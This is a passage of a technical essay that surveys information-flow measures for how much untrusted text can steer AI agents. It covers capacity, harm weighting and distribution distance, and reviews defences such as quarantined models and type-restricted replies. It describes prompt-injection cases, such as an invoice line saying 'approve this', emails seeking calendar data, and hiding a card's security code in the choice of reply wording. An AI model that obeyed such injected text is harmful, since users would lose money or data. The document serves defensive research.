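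Chothia and colleagues propose comparing probabilities instead. Their measure averages log₂ [Pr_impl(o) / Pr_spec(o)] over the outputs o that the implementation produces for each trusted input, then averages the results over the inputs. A fair die now loses 0 bits and a die that always lands on six loses 2.58. A summariser that picks at random among the 64 good summaries also loses 0 bits, but one that always writes the same good summary loses 6, even though its users still get a good summary.

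The measure is also undefined if the implementation ever produces an output that the specification rules out. For the invoice assistant, the specification rules out approving any amount over the limit, so the measure is 0 if r = 0 and undefined if r is one in a thousand or 1, which makes it a yes-or-no test again. A specification that tolerates some error would avoid this, and a reference agent could perhaps supply the specification's probabilities. But for free text, someone would still have to estimate the probability of every summary an assistant might write.

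### Capacity in code models

Code generation seems a more promising place to apply these ideas because its benchmarks include reference solutions. *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (Tai, 2026) measures a code model's "capacity" as the mutual information between a problem's canonical solution and the code the model generates. This has the same form as program transmission, with the canonical solution as the specification's output.

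It also inherits the reversed-verdict problem. Suppose a model writes different code for every problem and all of it fails. Someone who knows the model well can still tell from the code which problem it was written for, then look up the canonical solution. Capacity is therefore at its maximum, even though the model has solved none of the problems.

Tai uses capacity in a wider argument about filters that clean up a prompt before the model reads it. Let p be the original prompt, p̃ a version that an attacker has altered, and h a deterministic filter. If both filtered prompts still reveal the task C almost completely, they must have information about C in common:

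I(h(p); h(p̃)) ≥ H(C) − H(C | h(p)) − H(C | h(p̃))

Tai concludes that a filter can't be certified as a defence just because the model still passes its tests, since the filter must leave a channel open between the original prompt and the altered one. The inequality is correct, but it guarantees shared information about the task, which a good filter should keep. An ideal filter would leave clean prompts alone and restore altered ones exactly. The two filtered prompts would then be identical, so they would share as much information as possible.

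For the numerical version, Tai simplifies the full task to the type and sign of the expected outputs in up to three worked examples in the prompt. The minimum shared information is about 1.2 bits for HumanEval and 1.7 bits for MBPP, two sets of programming problems. These minimums hold only if the filter keeps the examples, and a model can often solve the problem without them. Removing the examples from HumanEval prompts reduced the share of problems CodeLlama solved by only 1.8 percentage points, but it lowered the bound to 0. A related bound, on how much the outputs from the clean and altered prompts can share, assumes that the model answers each prompt independently, with no tools, retrieval or memory, which excludes most agents.

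The experiments covered four small code models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The alterations included synonyms, renamed variables and added comments, and some contained instructions to skip security checks. The tests did not measure whether an attacker achieved a goal. Tai required a filter to reduce the estimated information shared by the prompts by at least 25% without increasing the information shared by the two outputs. None of the 28 combinations of filter and model that kept performance within five points met all the requirements.

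It would be a mistake to read much into that result.

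## Channel capacity: counting what an attacker can make a system do

Channel capacity, the worst-case alternative to contamination, is the most information an input can send to an output, over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max I(U; O), over every distribution of U

Here U is the untrusted input, O is the output, and everything else stays fixed. Tai's "capacity" for code models is a different quantity because it uses a given set of problems and doesn't maximise over anything.

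Assuming the worst case suits integrity better than secrecy. A password thief doesn't choose the victim's password, so assuming the most revealing distribution of passwords may exaggerate the leak. But an attacker who sends an email does choose its text, and can pick the version that has the most effect. In the four-cell broadcast program of Chothia and colleagues, contamination falls to 0 when errors are certain to occur, but capacity stays at 4 bits because an attacker who controlled the errors could still produce any of 16 outputs from the same four cells.

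### Counting feasible values

Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009), in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence*, apply this idea to integrity. For a deterministic program with its other inputs fixed, they define the influence of an untrusted input on a value as

influence = log₂ |F|

where F is the feasible value set, meaning all the values an attacker can make the output take by choosing the untrusted input, and |F| is how many there are.

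This is the same as channel capacity for such programs. The input fully determines the output, so H(O | U) is 0 and the mutual information is H(O). That entropy is largest, at log₂ |F|, when all the feasible values are equally likely. An attacker can reach this maximum by finding one input for each feasible value and picking among those inputs at random. Real attackers have no reason to pick at random, but an influence of 3 bits still means that they can steer the output to any one of eight values.

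In one of their examples, a program checks that an untrusted 32-bit number is below 16 before using it. The attacker can supply about 4.3 billion numbers, but only 16 get past the check, so the influence is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Taint tracking would mark the result as untrusted with or without the check.

In another example, the program tests a condition on the untrusted input and sets the output to one of two 32-bit constants, say all 0s or all 1s. The attacker can flip every bit of the output, so a tracker that marked individual bits would mark all 32. But the output has only two possible values, so the influence is 1 bit.

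### Capacity in the invoice example

If the whole invoice is untrusted, the verdict's capacity is 1 bit for every assistant. An attacker can always get an approval by writing an amount within the limit, and a rejection by writing an amount over the limit and leaving out "approve this". The assistant that never obeys "approve this" therefore has the same capacity as the one that always obeys it.

If the amount is fixed above the limit and only the sentence is untrusted, the two measures come apart for assistants that sometimes obey. Without the sentence, the assistant always rejects. With it, the assistant approves with probability r. The capacity of a channel like this has a known formula:

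C = log₂ [ 1 + r · (1 − r)^((1 − r)/r) ]

| Probability of obeying (r) | Feasible verdicts | log₂ of feasible verdicts (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Counting feasible values is again a yes-or-no test, because it treats an assistant that obeys one time in a thousand like one that always obeys. The definition is sound for the deterministic programs it covers, but language models usually sample their output. The full capacity rises steadily with r and, unlike contamination, doesn't drop when the attacker puts the sentence on every invoice. It looks more promising than contamination or the feasible value set as a measure of partial injection, provided someone has already separated the injected sentence from the rest of the invoice.

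### Separating attacks from false alarms in machine code

Newsome and colleagues wanted to fix the false alarms that taint tracking raises in ordinary software. Many attacks on network servers overwrite a jump target, the memory address of the next instruction to run. A tracker can catch these attacks by raising an alarm whenever untrusted data affects a jump target. But programs also use input legitimately to choose what to run next. For example, a server might read a request's type and jump to the code that handles it, which would set off the same alarm.

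To measure influence, the method records one run of the program and translates its instructions into a logical formula that links the input to the jump target. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, can then check whether any input leads to a given target. The method counts the targets by using the solver to find one feasible target, adding a condition that rules it out, and repeating the search. If the solver finds 16 targets and proves there are no more, the influence is exactly 4 bits.

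Counting members one by one is impractical for sets with billions of them, so analysts estimate the size of large sets. One way is to draw 32-bit values at random and have the solver test whether each is feasible. If a quarter are, the set has about 2³⁰ members and the influence is about 30 bits. If the set had only a million members, about one draw in 4,000 would succeed, so the estimate would need far more draws. Model counters, which are solvers that count solutions, can help with such sets.

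False alarms had at most 4.17 bits of influence, or about 18 possible targets, while real attacks had roughly 26 to 32 bits. The weakest attack could reach tens of millions of addresses, and an attacker with 32 bits can choose any address. A cut-off at 10 or 20 bits would therefore have classified every case correctly. The attacks included those used by Blaster and Slammer, two worms that spread across the internet in 2003.

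The method covers only inputs that follow the same path through the program as the recorded run. Other paths might allow other targets, so the result can understate the influence over the whole program. In the example with two constants, a recorded run takes one branch and produces one constant. That constant is the only feasible value along that path, so the measured influence is 0 bits instead of 1. This is the same implicit-flow problem that occurs in taint tracking. Analysing every path would avoid it but usually requires too much computation.

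### A faster bound from network flow

*Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity* (McCamant and Ernst, 2008) describes a way to bound capacity with less computation. It treats a run of a program as a network of pipes, in which each value is a pipe whose capacity is the number of bits the value can hold. The maximum flow from the marked inputs to the outputs is an upper bound on the information that gets through, whereas plain taint tracking shows only whether any route exists from input to output.

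The method was designed for secrets, but the same calculation works if the marked inputs are untrusted and the outputs are trusted. It also accounts for implicit flows through branches. It would give about 1 bit for the two-constant example, because all the influence has to pass through one true-or-false test. Its result for the range check would probably be much too high, because it counts a copied 32-bit number as 32 bits even if an earlier check has limited the number to 16 values.

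MIT CSAIL's *Quantitative information flow measurement* uses a photograph of a face to show that the bound is useful but loose. Its tool found that two of four image-editing effects kept less than 1% of the original information. It estimated that the other two, one of which swirled the face, kept all of it. Swirling the picture in the opposite direction does make the face much more recognisable, although rounding had probably destroyed some information that the tool didn't account for.

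McCamant and Ernst showed that the method can handle large software by testing it on five real programs, three of which had more than 250,000 lines of code. One test exposed a previously unknown bug. In *Quantitative Information Flow Measurement*, McCamant proposes combining the two approaches by using the faster flow analysis to find the narrowest point in the network, then applying the slower model counting there.

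### The capacity of a model's reply

None of these tools can analyse a large language model. A formula representing billions of arithmetic operations is far too large for a solver, and in a flow network almost every connection inside the model would have a high capacity. But the form of the reply alone gives an upper limit. If a model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 200-token reply can carry at most about 3,300 bits, while a yes-or-no answer can carry at most 1 bit.

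The capacity limit for free text is probably loose, because many of the strings it includes are nonsense. An attacker can still use much of that capacity, since a model that obeys "reply with the following text" lets the attacker write the reply.

A system can therefore reduce capacity by restricting the reply. One group of designs starts from the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Like the system of Wu and colleagues, it keeps untrusted content away from the planner. A quarantined model with no tools reads the content and puts its answers into variables, which the planner can pass along without seeing their contents. Dongol explains that an injection then cannot add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong, although the plan still uses that answer.

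The planner still can't handle context-dependent tasks such as approving an invoice, because it can't see the amount. More recent designs let the planner read the quarantined model's answer if it is a Boolean (true or false), a number, or an item from a fixed list. The number of possible answers then limits how much untrusted content can influence the planner's decisions.

### Tests of restricted replies

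*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on three tasks. The quarantined model could return only integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from lists that the designer had checked in advance.

For the shopping task, it read each product review and returned two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The planner saw only the median scores and the number of reviews. For the calendar task, it turned an email thread into a list of proposed time slots. For the bug-fixing task, it read a bug report and returned a type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number, a first and last line, and a role. Another model wrote several repair plans from this information, and a judge that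 had read the bug report picked one by returning its number.

Each attack used one fixed injection. A review told the shopping agent that the product was a banned substance, an email asked for the user's calendar data, and a bug report asked for an unrelated file. The attack success rate is the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's stated goal.

| Task | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, restricted |
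|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not measurably reduce successes on the first two tasks, but it reduced them by about a third on the last. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the importance of natural-language context in bug reports. That seems plausible, because a list of line numbers can show where a bug is but not what the program should have done.

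The zeros in these tests were guaranteed by design, because a planner that never reads the injected sentence can't follow it. An attacker could instead target the quarantined model and tell it to give a product a score of 0. Taking the median limits the damage from one such review, but it wouldn't help if most of the reviews were fake. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent such manipulation, which they consider arguably distinct from prompt injection.

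The method's safety comes mainly from the form of the answer, and low capacity is a partly separate benefit. The two scores for a review have 121 possible combinations, or 6.9 bits, but other answers can carry much more. In a repository with 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each, identifying one suspicious place takes 12 bits for the file, 10 for each of two line numbers and 3 for its role, or 35 bits in total. An attacker needs only 32 bits to choose any jump target in a 32-bit program. An unrestricted integer has no limit and could encode a whole sentence. Jacob and colleagues rely on the planner not reading numbers as instructions, and they cap the length of lists to prevent attacks that hide text in a long series of values.

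*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) makes capacity part of the security policy. Its system, FIDES, is the label-based defence that Cai and colleagues used as a comparison. FIDES ranks types of data by how much information they can carry, with Booleans at the bottom, fixed lists above them and free text at the top. Each piece of data has a label giving its source and type. A policy can then allow an untrusted Boolean to affect a privileged action while blocking untrusted text, on the grounds that the Boolean limits untrusted influence to 1 bit.

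One of their examples is a request to check three emails and create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. The quarantined model first returns true or false, and the planner uses this to decide whether to create the event. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. The emails have 1 bit of influence over whether an event appears but far more over what it contains, so an attacker might be able to invite anyone to a meeting at any time. Costa and colleagues note a similar problem with summaries, since an email could cause a summary to come out empty. They suggest a stricter policy that also requires the contents of a tool call to be trusted.

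They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. They corrected AgentDojo's automatic scores by hand and left out attacks that only changed text without changing the agent's plan or leaking anything, so the zero doesn't mean that no attacker influenced the output. The checks also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack:

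| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

However, these figures aren't evidence about restricted replies, because Costa and colleagues tested a version without the mechanism that enforces reply types. They left it out because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it. It would matter most in banking and Slack, where they classify more than 40% of tasks as requiring the planner to see some of the data before choosing its next step.

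Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) run a more direct test in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. Their system replaces untrusted parts of a web page, such as reviews and comments, with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs something from a hidden part, it asks a quarantined model a question and specifies whether the answer should be a Boolean, a number, a date or an item from a list. The agent can make up these questions as it works, whereas Jacob and colleagues fixed theirs in advance.

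Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker whose text enters a model's context can make that model output anything. Under this assumption, the feasible value set contains every value of the chosen type, so the capacity of each answer is easy to calculate. A Boolean has a capacity of 1 bit, and a choice from eight items has a capacity of 3 bits. But the agent may ask many questions, and even one-bit answers can add up.

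The evaluation used ten purpose-built websites with ten tasks each, and half the tasks required untrusted content. It tested three agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents completed about as many tasks with the masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test with injected pages, no attack succeeded. On tasks from a copy of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the agents performed slightly worse. The loss disappeared when the quarantined model could also return user-approved free text, which suggests that some ordinary tasks need the wider channel.

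The guarantee depends on labelling the page correctly, and it applies only to which actions the agent takes. One task asks how much money the user sent to a particular person on Tuesday. If an attacker controlled the covered text, the quarantined model could return the wrong number, and the agent would report it to the user.

### Why the gap disappears for language models

In the machine-code tests, a cut-off worked because malicious input had much more influence than legitimate input. Normal programs each have a short list of places to jump to, and almost none need to let their input choose an arbitrary address.

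Many legitimate uses of language models need a wide channel. A translation of an email, for example, should change with nearly every word of the email. Channel capacity, like contamination, gives the same number to an honest summary and one that an attacker has dictated. For a 200-token summary, that number is a ceiling of about 3,300 bits. A cut-off low enough to stop the attacker would also prevent the assistant from summarising anything.

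An attack can also require very little influence. An assistant's decision to approve or reject a payment is one bit, whether the payment is for 10 or 86,400. If the rent in the AgentDojo task with the landlord's notice can rise by any whole number of euros from 0 to 1,023, choosing the increase takes 10 bits of influence. Choosing between the landlord and one other account as the recipient takes 1 bit. A limit of 5 bits would block the rent increase but allow the theft, because the harm depends far more on which values the attacker can reach than on how many.

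A fixed list can help if the designer leaves the dangerous values off it. If the payment tool accepts only recipients whom the user has already saved, the notice can't cause the rent to be sent to a stranger. The designer of the invoice assistant can't leave approval off the list, because the assistant has to be able to approve invoices.

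## Weighting influence by the harm it can do

A count of bits weights every outcome equally, whether it is a rent increase or a theft. Researchers who study leaks of secrets solved a similar problem by measuring what an attacker can do with the leaked information.

### Leaks of similar size with different consequences

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, objected to measuring leaks with entropy and mutual information, because neither shows how easily an attacker can guess the secret. The argument rests on a pair of programs. For a 64-bit secret whose values are all equally likely, they work as follows:

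- The all-or-nothing program outputs the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and outputs 1 otherwise.
- The nine-bit program always outputs the last nine bits of the secret.

Both programs are deterministic, so the leak equals the entropy of the output. The all-or-nothing program outputs 1 with probability ⅞ and each of the 2⁶¹ multiples of 8 with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Its leak is therefore ⅞ log₂ (8/7) + 2⁶¹ · 2⁻⁶⁴ · 64 ≈ 0.17 + 8 = 8.17 bits.

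| | All-or-nothing program | Nine-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaked (bits) | 8.17 | 9 |
| Uncertainty remaining (bits) | 55.83 | 55 |
| Chance of guessing the secret in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Min-entropy leakage (bits) | 61 | 9 |

By mutual information the nine-bit program is slightly worse, although it leaves the secret almost impossible to guess. The last row is Smith's alternative, which starts from the guess itself. The vulnerability V(S) of a secret S is the probability of its most likely value, and so the attacker's chance of guessing it in one try. V(S | O) is the average chance once the attacker has seen the output O. Then

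min-entropy leakage = log₂ [ V(S | O) / V(S) ]

The all-or-nothing program raises the chance from 2⁻⁶⁴ to about 2⁻³, a factor of 2⁶¹.

Min-entropy leakage still assumes an attacker who gets one guess and loses nothing if it is wrong. Smith compares the all-or-nothing program with one that reveals everything except the last three bits of the secret. Both leak about 61 bits by this measure. An attacker with several guesses would prefer the program that hides three bits, because it always leaves only eight candidates. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the attacker knows when that program has revealed the secret.

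Min-entropy by itself also wouldn't help much with integrity. Smith proves that when a program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, which is the channel capacity. Applying it to untrusted input would again amount to counting feasible values.

### Gain functions

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, replaced the single guess with a gain function, a table saying how much each outcome is worth to the attacker. For secrets, the table gives a value g(w, x) to making guess w when the secret is x. An attacker who knows only the probabilities p(x) picks the guess with the highest expected gain:

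V_g = max over w of Σ p(x) · g(w, x)

After seeing an output, the attacker updates the probabilities and picks again. If an exact guess is worth 1 and any other guess is worth 0, V_g is Smith's vulnerability. Other tables can give positive values to guesses that are close or partly right.

In the alarm example, this weighting separates Smith's programs. Suppose a correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −1, and the attacker can decline to guess and score 0. With the all-or-nothing program, the attacker guesses only when the output is the secret, for an expected gain of ⅛. With the program that hides three bits, a guess would be right one time in eight, for an expected gain of −¾, so the attacker does better not to guess. If the attacker instead gets eight guesses and no penalty, the expected gain is 1 with the program that hides three bits and still about ⅛ with the all-or-nothing program.

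The 2012 paper defined leakage by a ratio of gains. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues later argued in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that a difference is often more meaningful. In their example, a system holds 1,000 users' passwords of 10 bits each and reveals one of them. This raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ for an attacker who wants the entire database, and from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1 for an attacker who wants any single password. Both chances grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 10 bits, but the differences are practically 0 and about 0.999. Differences also allow gains to be negative and to be amounts of money, so an attacker can weigh the expected profit against the cost of trying.

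Gain functions are still used to measure leakage of secrets. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) defines them over the actions an adversary can take, including guessing the secret.

### An integrity version

Additive leakage can be adapted to integrity. In the secrecy version, an attacker sees an output and then acts on it. In a prompt injection, the attacker acts first, by writing the untrusted input u, and gains or loses by whatever output o follows. Let g(o) be the value of the output to the attacker, and let u₀ be the untrusted content with no injection in it. The harm-weighted influence is

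W = max over u of Σ Pr(o | u) · g(o) − Σ Pr(o | u₀) · g(o)

This is the attacker's best expected gain over the inputs it can choose, minus what it would gain without an injection.

Suppose the invoice assistant receives an invoice with the amount fixed at 86,400, which is over the limit, and the attacker gains that amount if the assistant approves it and nothing if the assistant rejects it. Without the sentence "approve this", the attacker gains nothing. With it, the expected gain is 86,400 · r, where r is again the probability that the assistant obeys. W is therefore 0 for an assistant that never obeys, 86.40 for one that obeys one time in a thousand, and 86,400 for one that always obeys. W doesn't depend on how many invoices contain the sentence.

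The weights matter more when an attacker can control different things in the agents being compared. For example, one agent might let an attacker choose among 1,024 harmless openings for a reply, while another might let the attacker decide whether a payment is made.

| What the attacker can change | Channel capacity (bits) | Harm-weighted influence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a reply, from 1,024 harmless options | 10 | 0 |
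| Payment of 86,400, agent always obeys | 1 | 86,400 |
| Payment of 86,400, agent obeys 1% of the time | 0.005 | 864 |

The wording agent is by far the most exposed of the three when measured by capacity. Weighting by harm reverses the order and puts even the agent that rarely obeys above the wording agent.

For secrets, a small capacity offers some protection whatever the gain function. Alvim and colleagues cite the Miracle Theorem, by which a program with one bit of output can at most double the gain an attacker would expect from guessing without seeing the output, provided gains are never negative. Integrity has no such guarantee. An attacker who sends no injection gains nothing from the over-limit invoice, and one bit of influence raises that gain from 0 to 86,400.

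The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the limit is 50,000 and a fraudster can bill any amount up to 86,400 for work nobody did. An honest assistant will approve a bill for 50,000 without any injection. If u₀ is a genuine invoice worth nothing to the fraudster, W is therefore 50,000 even when r = 0, and the measure counts ordinary fraud as prompt injection. It seems better to use the fraudster's best invoice without an instruction as the baseline. W is then 0 when r = 0 and 36,400 when r = 1. But it is also 0 when r = ½, because billing 86,400 with an injected instruction has an expected value of only 43,200, less than the 50,000 the fraudster can get without one.

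Penalties can produce the same effect. If an attacker loses 10,000 for each rejected attempt and the baseline is 0, they can't expect to profit from an assistant that obeys less than about 10% of the time, so W is 0. This is reassuring only if attackers are penalized for failed attempts, and a stranger emailing from a throwaway account probably isn't.

### Evidence from software bugs

The best evidence that counting outcomes can mislead comes from ordinary software. Automated testing finds bugs faster than developers can fix them, and in December 2024 Google's Syzbot listed 1,561 open bugs in the Linux kernel. In *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, Lacombe and Bardin (2025) set out to rank such bugs by how much control each gives an attacker.

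They illustrate the problem with a program that copies a message into a 256-byte space and has two bugs. The first bug lets the attacker make the program try to copy between 2⁶⁴ − 40 and 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, which is far more memory than any computer has, so the program always crashes. The second lets the attacker make the program copy between 257 and 296 bytes, overwriting up to 40 bytes of neighbouring memory with data the attacker chooses. The attacker can use this to take over the program. Taint tracking can't distinguish the two bugs because it marks the size as untrusted in both cases. Counting the possible sizes can't either, because each bug allows exactly 40, or 5.3 bits.

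Lacombe and Bardin define several degrees of control over a variable at a given point in a program:

- The domain of control is the feasible value set under another name.
- Weak control means that the set has at least two values.
- Strong control means that it includes every value the variable could hold.
- Quantitative control is the logarithm of the size of the set, divided by the logarithm of the number of values the variable could hold.
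- Weighted quantitative control is the total weight of the values in the set, divided by the total weight of all values the variable could hold.

Taint guarantees only that an attacker doesn't have even weak control over an untainted variable. One proposed weighting for buffer overflows gives an overflow of x bytes a weight proportional to 1/x, because small overflows hit nearby data that is often useful to an attacker. With this weighting, the bug that always crashes scores almost 0, and the dangerous one scores log₂ 41 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.084.

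To apply weights, we need to know which values the attacker can reach, not just how many. The Shrink and Split algorithm finds these values as a list of ranges. Like the 2009 method of Newsome, McCamant and Song, it starts with a formula for one recorded run and uses a constraint solver. Suppose a variable could hold 0 to 255 and the attacker can reach 0–9 and 20–29. The solver finds the smallest and largest feasible values, which shrinks the range to 0–29. It then looks for a value in that range that the attacker can't reach, and finds, say, 14. The algorithm splits the range there and repeats the process on each side, which gives 0–9 and 20–29, and stops because neither range has gaps.

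A set with many gaps, such as all the even numbers, would need a huge number of splits. One variant avoids this by first finding bits that never change (in binary, an even number always ends in 0). The tests also capped the number of splits at 100. If the algorithm stops early, it still gives two sets, one guaranteed to include the whole answer and one guaranteed to lie inside it.

One benchmark had 39 programs with well-understood behaviour, including 14 real vulnerabilities. The other had 26 memory bugs from Magma, a collection for evaluating bug-finding tools. Across 251 cases, Shrink and Split gave a more precise set than the 2009 algorithm in 135 and a less precise one in 11. Shrink and Split took 11 minutes in total, while the 2009 algorithm took over two hours. Taint tracking reported influence in 24 cases where the attacker had none.

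Lacombe and Bardin sorted 15 vulnerabilities into low, medium and high danger. The weighted score matched their own manual analysis on all 15, and the unweighted count matched on 7. CVSS, the standard severity rating, matched on 6 of the 12 vulnerabilities that had one. Two bugs in U-Boot, a program that starts up devices, had unweighted scores of 15.97 and 15.6. Weighting left the first score unchanged but lowered the second to 0.51, because the second bug allows only enormous writes that crash the device. The analysis also showed that an earlier human assessment of another U-Boot bug had overlooked security checks that stop most of its writes.

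The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the weights, the cut-offs and the correct answers, though they report that similar weights gave equivalent results. Their comparison may also slightly understate how well the unweighted count performs. Their table lists an unweighted score of 10⁻⁵ for a bug that lets an attacker reach any of the 2⁴⁸ addresses that a 64-bit program can use. That is roughly the plain share of 64-bit values, 2⁴⁸ ÷ 2⁶⁴. Their logarithmic definition gives 48 ÷ 64 = 0.75, which would have correctly put the bug in the high category. This discrepancy doesn't affect the examples with equal or nearly equal counts.

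The Magma test is more independent because the tool started from a single input per bug and needed almost no human help. The tool's scores closely matched 9 of the 11 available CVSS ratings for bugs that cause out-of-bounds writes. In the two mismatches, the ratings were high but the attacker controlled neither where the program wrote nor what it wrote.

Weighted quantitative control adds up the weights of all reachable values, whereas W takes only the largest. Suppose one agent lets an attacker set a payment to any whole amount from 1 to 1,000, and another allows only 86,400. If each amount's weight equals the amount, adding ranks the first agent as more dangerous, with a total of 500,500 against 86,400, although an attacker who gets one payment would much prefer the second. Adding probably makes more sense for memory bugs, where the value an attacker needs depends on the layout of the target's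 memory, so having many options helps.

### How reliably an attack works

Neither kind of weight shows whether an attack depends on luck. Lacombe and Bardin treat reliability as a separate aspect of a bug, and had already studied it with Girol in *Quantitative robustness for vulnerability assessment* (2024). In that paper, the attacker chooses one input without knowing the conditions outside their control, and quantitative robustness is the share of those conditions under which the attack works.

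For an email assistant, the uncontrolled conditions include what the user asks and which other messages are in the inbox. Suppose there are ten equally likely requests, and one injected text works for three of them while another works for the other seven. The robustness is 0.7, because the attacker does best by sending the second text. Testing each request with whichever text works for it would show success on all ten and exaggerate the danger from an attacker who can't see the request.

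W can include reliability if its expectation also covers these conditions, weighted by how likely they are. W then equals the success rate of the best attack if the attacker's goal has a value of 1, every other outcome has a value of 0, and the goal never happens without an injection. The unweighted share of conditions in which the attack succeeds can differ from this rate, because it counts a request that users make once a year as much as one they make every day.

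### Who writes the table

Someone still has to decide which outcomes are harmful and whose losses count. An injection that deletes a user's files may gain the attacker nothing, in which case weighting by the attacker's gains would give it a weight of 0. Weighting by the user's losses covers attacks meant only to cause damage as well as those made for gain, but it also means protecting against some attacks nobody would bother to make.

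Lacombe and Bardin acknowledge that their method needs expert insight to choose the weights, but suggest that this can be an advantage because each project can set its own weights. Their experts' job was fairly easy because the outcome was a number, such as a size or an address, and one short formula or rule covered every value it could take.

Some comparisons need no weights. If an attacker can force on agent B every outcome it can force on agent A, its best outcome with A can't be worth more than its best outcome with B under any table of weights. But agents with different tools rarely meet this condition. KOOBE, a tool for building attacks on the Linux kernel, ranks bugs only under a similarly strict condition, and Lacombe and Bardin report that KOOBE couldn't have compared any two of the vulnerabilities they ranked.

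There is no complete list of outcomes for an agent that can send messages, edit files and make payments, and the harm of an outcome can depend on facts outside that outcome. For example, if the attacker can read the reply, an injected instruction could tell the agent to use number 417 of the 1,024 harmless wordings when the security code on the user's card is 417. There are only 1,000 three-digit codes, so the choice of wording can reveal any of them. A table that gives each wording a weight of 0 would not count this theft as harm.

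The weight for unforeseen outcomes is therefore hard to choose. If it is 0, any unforeseen attack counts as harmless. If it is the maximum, an attacker who can change even a few words of a summary gets the highest possible score, and for free text the measure becomes a yes-or-no test again.

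## Comparing output distributions when untrusted text changes

Another way to measure influence is to compare the model's possible outputs, and their probabilities, under two different pieces of untrusted text. This method needs no list of harmful outcomes. A model that samples its output has a probability distribution over outputs for each input. *AgentSecBench* (2026) accordingly describes a defended agent as a randomised map whose inputs include the trusted instructions and the untrusted content. Noninterference requires the output distribution to stay the same when the untrusted content changes, while a relaxed version allows it to change by up to a set distance.

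### Approximate noninterference

Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky proposed this relaxation for protecting secrets in their 2002 paper *Approximate Non-Interference*. In one example, a program outputs the last bit of a secret number half the time and the result of a fair coin flip the other half. If the secret is even, the output is 0 with probability ¾ and 1 with probability ¼. If it is odd, the probabilities swap. Both outputs are possible either way, so comparing only the lists of possible outputs shows no difference. Di Pierro and colleagues instead measure the largest change in any output's probability, which here is ¾ − ¼ = ½. They call two behaviours ε-confined when this largest change is ε.

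Di Pierro and colleagues' second example is a cash machine that accepts one PIN out of 10,000. A spy attacks it by entering a PIN at random. Two machines with different PINs behave differently, but the probability of any outcome differs between them by at most 1/10,000. Di Pierro and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat such machines as secure.

The size of ε determines how many runs an observer needs to tell two behaviours apart. In one calculation, an outcome has probability 7/12 under one behaviour and 8/12 under the other. With nine runs, the observer can guess the behaviour correctly about 60% of the time, and with 144 runs, about 84%. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of runs needed for the same confidence. The observer could be a tester checking whether an email changes an agent's behaviour. If an injected sentence raises the chance of a payment from zero to one in a thousand,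 a tester who does 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing the effect.

Comparing the probabilities of single outputs is misleading for text. Suppose a summariser picks among 1,024 equally likely summaries for one email and among 1,024 different, equally likely summaries for another. No summary's probability changes by more than 1/1,024, although the two emails never produce the same summary. The lecture slides *Approximate Relational Properties of Probabilistic Programs* give a stronger condition, in which ε limits the change in the probability of every event (any set of outcomes). The probability that the summary is one of the first email's 1,024 falls from 1 to 0, so ε is 1 here.

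### Three distances

Suppose the invoice assistant now makes occasional mistakes. When the amount is over the limit, it approves 1% of invoices without the sentence "approve this" and 10% of those with it. Let Q be its distribution over verdicts without the sentence and P the distribution with it.

Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, as in the stronger condition above:

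TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)| = ½ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09

Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, over the outcomes that P produces:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(o) log₂ [ P(o) / Q(o) ] = 0.1 log₂ 10 + 0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.21 bits

This measure isn't symmetric, and swapping P and Q gives 0.10 bits. Unlike contamination, it uses one fixed baseline, so it doesn't require a guess about how common attacks are.

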